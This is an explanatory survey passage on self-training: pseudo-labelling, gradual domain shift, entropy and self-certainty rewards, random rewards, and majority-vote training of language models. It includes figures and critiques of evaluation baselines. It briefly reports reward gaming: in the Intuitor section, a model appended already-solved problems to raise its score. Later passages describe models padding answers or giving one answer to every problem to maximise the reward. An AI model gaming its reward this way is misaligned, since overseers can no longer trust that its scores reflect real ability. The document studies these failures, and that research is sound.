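| Object photographs (STL-10 → CIFAR-10) | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

Consistency training improved on plain pseudo-labels in every row, by as much as 19 points. Without pseudo-labels, entropy minimisation left the model worse than the unadapted one in five of six rows. Earlier researchers had done well with a similar entropy objective, and Wei and colleagues attributed the difference to an additional technique in that earlier work that trains the network to represent both kinds of picture alike.

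In three rows, the starting accuracy is below 60%, so at least one class must have had more than a third of its inputs mislabelled. Pseudo-labels helped anyway, so the theorem's starting condition is sufficient but not necessary. The figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best accuracy during training, measured with labels from the new dataset.

### Shifts that arrive in small steps

When the starting model does too poorly on a new kind of input, intermediate data can sometimes help it adapt. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example with two numbers per input. Cats start at (1, 1) and dogs at (−1, −1), and the classifier uses only the sign of the second number. The cats then shift to (1, 1/3) and later to (1, −1/3), while the dogs shift to the opposite points. After the second shift, the classifier gets every animal wrong, and self-training on the final data only reinforces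 its wrong answers.

Self-training after each shift solves the problem. After the first shift, every pseudo-label is still correct, but the second number now separates the classes less widely. Suppose the classifier scores each input by multiplying it by a weight vector of length at most 1, and must score every cat at least 1 and every dog at most −1. This requires a weight of at least 0.8 on the first number. That classifier also classifies every animal correctly after the second shift. The new information came from the positions of the unlabelled inputs, and the limit on the weights made the classifier use it.

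The general theorem covers linear classifiers whose weight vector has a length of at most R. It uses the ramp loss, which is 0 for a prediction on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, 1 for a wrong prediction, and in between for a correct but weaker one. If no input moves further than ρ in one shift from distribution P to distribution Q, with ρ < 1/R, then with unlimited unlabelled data

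loss on Q after self-training ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × (loss on P before) + α*

where α* is the loss of the best such classifier on Q. The proportions of the two classes must also stay the same. If the starting loss is zero and the classes remain separable, the loss stays at zero however many shifts follow. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly. With ρR = 0.5, the factor is 4, so a starting loss of 0.1% could reach 6.4% after three shifts even if α* is zero.

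Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of data on which this exponential growth happens. The loss doubles about every two shifts, although one fixed classifier would label everything correctly throughout. Some cats move close to the boundary in one shift and cross it in the next. The classifier then pseudo-labels them as dogs, so training on those labels doesn't move the boundary, and the number of cats crossing doubles each time. From an initial error of 1%, the classifier misclassifies 32.5% of all inputs after 12 shifts. Because the boundary never moves, self-training does no better or worse here than leaving the classifier alone. Without any shift, the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of rounds, though a single round can still double it.

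In experiments on two datasets, gradual adaptation did much better than these worst cases. One dataset had handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, with labels only for the nearly upright ones. The other had photographs of high-school seniors, with gender labels for 1905 to 1935 and a test set from 1969 to 1973.

| Accuracy on the final images | Rotated digits | School portraits |
|---|---|---|
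| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all the unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The step-by-step method depended on regularisation, here dropout and batch normalisation. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, its accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without. With soft pseudo-labels, accuracy was 44.1%. Soft labels had beaten hard ones in the tests of confirmation bias, but here they changed the model too little.

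The inputs themselves must move gradually. Kumar and colleagues also tried slowly raising the share of fully rotated digits from 5% to 100%, with no digit ever partly rotated. Each digit still jumped by about 55 degrees, and accuracy was only 33.5%.

### Dropping or strengthening a misleading feature

A shift can also break a link between a feature and the label. Suppose the men in a set of training photographs all have one hair colour and the women another. A classifier trained to recognise gender will rely on hair colour, and will fail on photographs where hair colour and gender are unrelated. Chen, Wei and colleagues study when minimising entropy on the new photographs makes the classifier stop using hair colour in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020).

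The analysis replaces entropy with e^−|t|, a simpler function of the score t that also falls as the prediction becomes more confident. Suppose the face contributes m to the score and hair colour adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. If m is 3, the scores are 4 and 2, and their average loss is 0.077. Ignoring hair colour gives a score of 3 and a loss of 0.050, so training reduces the weight on hair. If m is 0, the scores are 1 and −1, and the loss is 0.37. Ignoring hair colour would give a score of 0 and a loss of 1, so training increases the weight on hair. Ignoring hair colour gives the lower loss only when m is above about 0.75.

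The result therefore depends on how many inputs the classifier can already recognise from the reliable features. Chen and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's weight on the misleading feature shrinks towards zero if that feature is unrelated to the label in the new data, and if the starting classifier is fairly accurate and does not rely on the feature too much. They also assume that the reliable features form well-separated groups with smooth, single-peaked distributions.

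A low average loss at the start does not guarantee that the weight on hair colour will shrink. Suppose the classifier is already right and almost certain about most photographs, but is uncertain about the rest and can judge them only by hair colour. The gradient from the confident majority is close to zero, so the uncertain minority determines the update and the weight on hair colour grows. The smoothness condition rules this out by requiring inputs of intermediate confidence, which push the weight down.

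Chen and colleagues tested this with neural networks on celebrity photographs and on handwritten digits they coloured. In the new data, colour was unrelated to the label.

| Link in the training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour matches gender every time | 81% | 88% |
| Digit colour matches the digit 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Digit colour matches the digit 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |

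Raising the misleading correlation during training by two percentage points turned a nine-point gain into a five-point loss. In the celebrity test, the network also kept training on the original labelled photographs, and hair colour had caused most of the mistakes it corrected. Chen and colleagues recommend large and diverse unlabelled datasets. If the new photographs had the same link between hair and gender as the old ones, hair colour would usually indicate the same gender as the face, and lowering entropy would not push the classifier to stop using hair colour.

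### Checking the assumptions on real data

The causal direction is the easiest assumption to check without labels, because it depends on how the data arise. Even so, Schölkopf and colleagues needed an "unclear" category for datasets with poor documentation or unfamiliar subject matter. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) also notes that the direction can be unclear, but says it is often simpler to determine in medicine, where some features cause an illness and others are its symptoms. Clusters can also be found without labels, but labels are needed to check whether they match the classes.

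Expansion is much harder to check because it concerns every possible input, and the images in any real dataset are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used an image generator, which can produce intermediate pictures. They trained a classifier on generated pictures of ten kinds of object, and it misclassified 6.26% of new ones. They then searched near each of 2,000 generated pictures for one that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the 2,000, they found one that differed by an average of about 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mistakes therefore had a neighbourhood about three times their size.

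Self-training with consistency then raised accuracy from 93.74% to 95.69% and corrected about two thirds of the nearby mistakes. The closest mistakes were the most likely to be corrected, as the theory predicts. But the test measured the neighbourhood of only one set of mistakes, while the theorem requires every small group to expand. Generated pictures may also be more smoothly connected than real ones.

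Checking the starting accuracy takes a modest number of labels per class. If the model gets three of 30 randomly chosen inputs from one class wrong, then with 95% confidence its error on that class is below 24%, which is under the one third that Wei and colleagues' theorem allows. Each class needs its own check, because a model with a low average error can still get most of one class wrong. Checking 1,000 classes this way would take 30,000 labels.

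## Language models rewarded for their own certainty

In 2025 several teams trained language models to be more certain of the text they write, with no other training signal. They reported gains on mathematics and coding tests close to those from training with checked answers. They argued that a model learns a lot of skill from its original training text but uses it unreliably, so favouring its more confident lines of reasoning should make it use that skill more reliably.

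### Three ways to lower the entropy of text

Agarwal and colleagues tried three methods. In entropy fine-tuning, the model writes an answer to an unlabelled problem, and gradient descent then lowers the total entropy of the answer's tokens:

L = Σ_t H(p_t)

where p_t is the model's distribution at token t. This is Tent's objective applied to text, except that the model has written most of the text itself.

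The reinforcement-learning method uses entropy as a reward, in one of two forms:

r_token(y) = −Σ_t H(p_t) and r_sequence(y) = Σ_t log p_t(y_t)

The token reward depends on the model's whole next-token distribution at every step, while the sequence reward is the log probability of the answer the model wrote. The two rewards have the same average over all the answers the model might write. Suppose four answers to one problem have total entropies of 20, 30, 40 and 50 nats, so their token rewards are −20, −30, −40 and −50. Agarwal and colleagues subtract from each reward the average of the other three, which gives weights of +20, +6.7, −6.7 and −20. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, whether or not either is correct.

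Their third method changes the logits directly and leaves the model's parameters alone. Before sampling each token, the system takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on the logits to lower the entropy of the next-token distribution, stopping at a floor between 0.1 and 0.5 nats. As with a classifier, the top token becomes more likely and always stays on top, but the others can change order. The steps lower a logit most when its token has probability e^−(1+H), where H is the current entropy. This is about 0.05 when the entropy is 2 nats, so a token near that probability can fall below one that was less likely.

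Agarwal and colleagues used 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts in the training experiments. The mathematics model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family with 7 billion parameters and extra mathematical training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The averages cover five mathematics tests and two coding tests.

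| Training | MATH-500 | Mathematics average | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, labelled | 48.2 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| RLOO, checked answers | 73.0 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO, checked answers | 71.8 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Entropy fine-tuning | 67.2 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Sequence-entropy reward | 67.2 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Token-entropy reward | 70.8 | 42.9 | 27.0 |

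The token-entropy reward came within a point of the best supervised method on both averages. However, Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement-learning runs. If they measured accuracy on that set, as is usual, the method still needed some labels.

Adjusting the logits helped less. On the mathematics tests, it raised the average score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.2% to 46.4%, while always picking the most probable token gave 45.1%. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it raised the share of main problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.6% to 10.7%, compared with 9.2% for GPT-4o. Those percentages correspond to three, seven and six problems out of 65, so the Qwen model solved one more problem than GPT-4o.

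The gains depended on the starting model and the task. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on checked answers raised MATH-500 accuracy from 40.6% to 52.0%, but the three entropy-trained versions reached only 41.0% to 42.2%. On a test of predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, a Qwen model went from 65.9% to at most 66.3% with entropy training. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poor guide to quality on this kind of task.

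### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a different measure of confidence in a method called Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, is the average over tokens of the divergence between a uniform distribution U and the model's prediction:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t), where KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ_j log(V p_j)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and V is the size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens the model can choose from (about 150,000 for Qwen2.5). Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in this sum, so the reward depends mostly on how close to zero the model sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens. With three options, a prediction of (0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001) has a self-certainty of 2.45, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has 1.98. By entropy, the second prediction is more certain, at 0.11 nats against 0.67. A model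 can therefore earn a high self-certainty while splitting most of its probability between two continuations.

Zhao and colleagues used this reward in GRPO, which compares the answers in a group. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven answers per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting what code outputs) |
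|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, checked answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The model trained on self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics than the one trained on checked answers and better on code, although neither had trained on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward covering the whole text, not just the final answer. The trained models wrote longer responses and began to reason in words before giving their code.

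The reward worked only when the current model scored its own answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model instead, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an extra problem that it had already solved. That text was easy to predict, so the score went up, but answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

### The last tokens, and a single problem

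Prabhudesai and colleagues use their average-entropy reward with GRPO and call the method RENT. To find where in a response low entropy matters, they measured how closely entropy in different parts of the response tracked accuracy before training. Entropy in the last part tracked accuracy much better than entropy in the first. Entropy over the final answer's tokens alone had a low correlation with accuracy, which they found counterintuitive. One possible reason is that by the time a model writes "12", its reasoning has already fixed the number, so it is nearly certain of the token whether or not the reasoning was sound.

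For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, RENT raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.2% to 82.3%, and on the 30 harder problems of the 2024 AIME from 11.0% to 27.0%. Except on GSM8K, models trained on the test problems themselves, without their answers. On GSM8K, where the training and test problems were separate, one of the six models that Prabhudesai and colleagues tried gained 11 points. The other five gained at most 1.1, although several of them had little room to improve.

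*One-shot Entropy Minimization* goes further and trains on one problem for ten steps, such as finding the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500, and from 48.9% to 65.1% on a test of short programs. Accuracy peaked at around step ten and then declined while the entropy kept falling.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* reports peak performance, and average scores could differ by a factor of two between runs that differed only in random seed. Second, although the training step uses no label, the researchers needed the answer to choose the problem, because they looked for one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The recorded answer to the sail problem was 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7.

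### Disputed starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards, and argued that most had understated how well the model did before training. One paper reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500, while it had scored 64% in a standardised evaluation. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested. The three researchers listed ordinary causes for the low baseline scores, such as a prompt in the wrong format, a parser that missed correct answers, an unsuitable sampling temperature and too low a limit on answer length.

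The papers described above have this problem. Agarwal and colleagues report a starting score of 43.8% for the same model on the same test, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* reports 53.0%. Measured from 64%, the gain from the token-entropy reward would be about 7 points instead of 27, and the gain from one-example training about 15 instead of 26.

Those corrections assume that the final scores were right. In the discussion, one reader objected that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to the trained models, leaving the gains intact. To find out, someone would have to test both versions of each model in the same way. The critics agreed that this would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the teams had not released the trained models. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which is weaker than saying the claims were probably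 false.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that one source of the low starting scores was the chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Instruction-tuned models receive their input in this template, but base models have never trained on it, and applying it to Qwen's base models lowered their accuracy substantially. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model getting used to the template, and accuracy mostly converged to what the base model scored without it.

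Zhao and colleagues' results with a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, show how large this effect can be. Before this training, the model scored 0.2% on GSM8K with a chat-style prompt, mostly because it wrote repetitive nonsense. After training on its own certainty, it scored 71.1%. Hardly any of that gain can come from learning new arithmetic. Training on checked answers instead raised the score to a similar 74.7%.

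Prabhudesai and colleagues anticipated the objection about formatting by also training each model with a reward that checked only whether the answer was in the required format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%, compared with 82.3% for RENT. Because they tested all three versions in the same way, this comparison is better evidence than a gain over a disputed starting score.

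### Rewards drawn at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B in ways that had little or nothing to do with being right. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter article by a member of the team, gives the gains on MATH-500 from the first release:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 24.6 |
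| 1 for an incorrect answer only | 21.2 |
| 1 for putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
| 1 at random | 15.8 |

The later conference version reports gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. In both sets of figures, random rewards produced most of the gain that correct rewards did.

A random reward is unrelated to what the model wrote, so each answer is as likely to get a positive weight as a negative one, and the expected update should be zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues confirmed this with the same model and two algorithms that follow the expected update closely, RLOO and REBEL. Accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose with true ones. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

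*Spurious Rewards* traces the gain to clipping, a step in GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability too far. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.1 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit only at 1.08, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the limit never holds it back. Clipping therefore reduces the effect of rewards for rare tokens but not for common ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

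Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. According to Interconnects, the share of its answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Most other models lack a habit that is both common and useful, which would explain why Llama and OLMo models gained little.

Random rewards are an awkward control for entropy rewards because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, so the two kinds of training may be doing something similar. The clipping explanation also fits the results of RENT and Intuitor, which use GRPO, better than those of Agarwal and colleagues, who used RLOO's way of comparing answers. In Oertell and colleagues' tests, that method did not change accuracy when the rewards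 were random.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging over five tests. The model scored 50.2% before this training, 52.8% with either random rewards or the format reward, 55.5% with self-certainty and 57.7% with RENT. Rewards that carried no information about certainty therefore produced about a third of RENT's gain. RENT's lead over self-certainty came largely from AIME, where a single problem changes the score by more than three points. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B when it trained with a chat-style prompt, so random rewards can help or hurt depending on the set-up.

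Agarwal and colleagues describe earlier work in which another team trained a model only to increase its entropy. Its scores also rose at first, before the model collapsed. If both raising and lowering entropy help early on, part of the early gain must have another cause, and learning the expected format is a likely one.

### Memorised problems

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases and reached the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, the Qwen model did not reproduce the missing text of any problem and answered 2% correctly.

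To test training on problems the model had not seen before, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, such as sums of fractions and powers, that take five or ten steps to evaluate. Only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability to solve them. They conclude that the earlier gains from spurious rewards came from recalling memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

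The experiment is less decisive for certainty rewards, since Wu and colleagues tested random, inverted and wrong-majority rewards but not entropy. Long arithmetic is also a narrow skill, and a model's confidence could be more reliable on algebra problems than on the fourth decimal place of a quotient.

OLMo models offer another check because their developers publish the training data, which anyone can search for test problems. Zhao and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model on self-certainty, and its MATH accuracy rose modestly, from 30.2% to 37.2%. Training on checked answers gave almost the same result, 37.4%.

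In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reported that training with random rewards raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts were strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a line in a set format. Without the instruction, the result was sharply different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training can only have brought out a skill that the model already had.

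Clipping, contamination and a strong starting model remain competing explanations. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the Qwen2.5 models came out, and warns that any reward can look useful on a test older than the model.

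### Which models gain

Training on one example had very different effects on different starting models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six tests of mathematics, logic and code.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 50.3 | 49.8 |
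| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained on checked answers | 49.3 | 44.5 |

The base model with the largest gain finished at about the level where the instruction-tuned one had started. Wu and colleagues also found only marginal gains when they trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on spurious rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues' gains are the main exception, since all their models were instruction-tuned. But those models were trained on the test problems, and the gains were small on GSM8K, where most of them had little room to improve.

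The pattern suggests that certainty training mostly does for a base model what instruction tuning would have done, which would also explain why the gains spread so widely. Training on a single problem about wind and sails raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 1.0% to 17.4%, which makes sense if the model learned to answer questions in a usable way. However, the base model must already have enough skill. Zhao and colleagues could not raise the near-zero accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, probably because it was unfamiliar with the chat template.

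Certainty training may therefore be more useful as a first stage than as a replacement for checked answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH-500 after one epoch of self-certainty training followed by one on checked answers, compared with 64.4% after two epochs on checked answers. In the one-example experiments, training on checked answers after entropy minimisation steadily improved accuracy, while the reverse order lowered it.

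### Repetition, brevity and slow decline

The choice of reward matters more the longer these methods run. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards by training the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with settings tuned separately for each reward. One of the rewards, agreement with the model's most common answer, does not measure certainty directly but belongs to the same family.

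| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Minus the average entropy per token | Padding with repeated text |
| Average log probability per token | Padding with repeated text |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |

The first three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of an answer is a product of numbers below 1, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and an answer of 100 tokens has 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty but can reward longer answers. Suppose 200 tokens of reasoning average 0.3 nats each. If the model then repeats itself for another 200 easily predicted tokens that average 0.01 nats, the average for the whole answer falls to 0.155, which improves the reward even though the reasoning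 is the same.

Zhao and colleagues also saw both failures. Answers quickly became shorter when the reward was the unaveraged log probability, and grew longer until training destabilised when it was the averaged version. Under a negative-entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B came to write the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak as with self-certainty, then declined steadily as its answers grew longer.

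He and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature or computing rewards on fresh answers instead of old ones delayed collapse for the entropy and probability rewards. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did little. The self-certainty reward was the least sensitive to these choices, but it also produced less improvement. Even with their most stable settings, an extended run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

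They explain the decline by what they call sharpening, in which training on any of these rewards makes the model favour the answers it already preferred even more strongly. They also cite earlier work that attributes the early gains to learning the right output format and the later losses to suppressing the words of uncertainty that mark a turn in the reasoning.

### One problem at a time

He and colleagues also looked at what certainty training does to a single answer. They took 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B on each for 100 epochs, with eight attempts per step. The reward was the average log probability. Before and after training, they checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

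In 22 of the 25 runs, the model became more confident in its answer, but whether the answer was correct did not change. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The direction of the change depended on which attempt earned the highest reward. In the two runs that improved, the most confident attempt was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong. In the run that got worse, the most confident attempt kept switching between correct and incorrect.

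Training on one problem could still change the answers to others. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the model's most confident attempt was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two problems it had not trained on. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. Similarly, image classifiers improved on new pictures after adapting only to ones they had misclassified.

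However, the two test problems were the same two whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the 25 runs. He and colleagues already knew that the model's confidence pointed to the right answer on these problems, and they offer this as the explanation.

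## Language models that treat their most common answer as correct

Majority-vote training has a language model attempt the same problem many times, takes the most common final answer as the label, and rewards the attempts that agree with it. Wording and token probabilities do not affect the vote, so "the answer is 12" and "so we get 12" count as the same answer. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces it. Researchers first described this confirmation bias in image classifiers.

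### Training on the vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the problems a model is about to be tested on. The method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), does the following for each unlabelled problem:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most frequent one. Despite the name "majority", it needs only more votes than any other answer.
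3. The method keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the winner and 0 if it does not.
4. A GRPO update raises the probability of the rewarded responses and lowers that of the others.

The table shows the average percentage accuracy of single attempts before and after training. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and the other three tests cover mathematics.

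| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same problems with their true answers. Its starting score of 46.7% is again far below the 64% it reached in a standardised evaluation, so part of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in a form the grader can parse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was probably also losing marks for something other than mathematics, because before training it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3%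 of those of medium difficulty. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on ordinary training sets, a method they call self-rewarded training, and tested on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems. In both cases, its accuracy on newer competitions peaked at about the level reached by training on true answers.

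### When the most common answer is right

Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote among three attempts is then right 65% of the time, and a vote among 31 is right about 87% of the time. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, extra attempts make the vote less accurate. It is right 35% of the time with three attempts and 13% of the time with 31.

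Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to separate two sources of error. In one, the model's most likely answer is wrong. In the other, the most likely answer is right, but a small sample happens to favour another. For a problem with two possible answers and a probability ρ of getting the right one, they show that the chance of a sample of m attempts disagreeing with the model's most likely answer is at most

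exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With 32 attempts and ρ = 0.7, the vote is wrong at most 8% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the same bound means that it is wrong at least 92% of the time. Sampling more attempts reduces the error from chance variation between samples, but not the error from the model favouring a wrong answer. Without outside information, a decisive vote doesn't show whether the answer is right.

When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only about 7%, so the right one will usually win. Zuo and colleagues argue that this scatter also limits the harm to training when the vote is wrong. On AIME 2024, the initial votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those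 that the true answers would have given. Most attempts were wrong but didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

That 92% overstates how well the rewards guide training, because most rewards can be right while the update still favours a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts produce 15 twice, 12 once and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 15. The seven other wrong answers correctly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are right. But GRPO then subtracts the average reward, 0.2, which leaves each 15 with a weight of +0.8 and every other answer with −0.2. The update therefore makes 15 more likely and all the other answers, including the correct one, less likely. If the ten attempts had instead produced 15 six times and 12 four times, every reward would have been wrong.

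Voting also fails on questions with several right answers. If a model is asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 and answers 13 most often, the vote penalises 11, 17 and 19, which are also correct. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies this problem and notes that most later versions of TTRL still depend on how often the model generates each answer.

### How voting sharpens a model's answers

In a March 2026 paper, He and colleagues derive the effect of repeated voting on a single problem. They analyse a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new model and the current one.

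Let p be the share of attempts that give the winning answer now, and q the share after the update. Only those attempts earn a reward of 1, so the expected reward is q. The cheapest way to reach q is to scale all the winning responses by one factor and all the others by another, so the objective becomes

q − β [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

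log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

The update therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). Solving for q gives

q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 0.40 grows to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. These are the largest steps possible in each round, because one gradient update covers only part of the distance. β = 1 is only an illustration, since He and colleagues' standard training runs had no such penalty.

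The formula does not depend on whether the most common answer is correct. Suppose the most common answer is 15 and the correct answer, 12, starts with a share of 0.35. As the share of 15 rises to 0.93, the share of 12 falls to 0.21, then 0.10, then 0.04.

He et al. prove that the most common answer's share of attempts converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes real progress. They checked both assumptions on four problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Their main experiments used only eight attempts per problem. If two answers have shares of 0.40 and 0.35, a vote of eight will often pick the less likely one, so luck in the early rounds could decide which answer the model converges on.

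The first assumption is also doubtful when a model trains on many problems together, because an update from one problem changes the answers to others. If no problem's most common answer changed, a trained model could score no higher than the original model's votes. In a comparison by He and colleagues, votes among 1,024 attempts by the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 50.8% of the time, while single attempts by the TTRL-trained model were right 68.1% of the time, so many of the most common answers must have changed from wrong to right. He and colleagues label the test AIME 2024, but the trained score is the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.

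### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Self-rewarded training worked less well on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems that Shafayat and colleagues describe as harder than MATH. Accuracy on the test competitions at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers. It then fell, while training on true answers kept improving the model slowly.

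The reward jumped just as the accuracy collapsed. By then, the model was writing what looked like random tokens, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. Image classifiers that minimise entropy reach the same kind of solution when they put every picture in one class.

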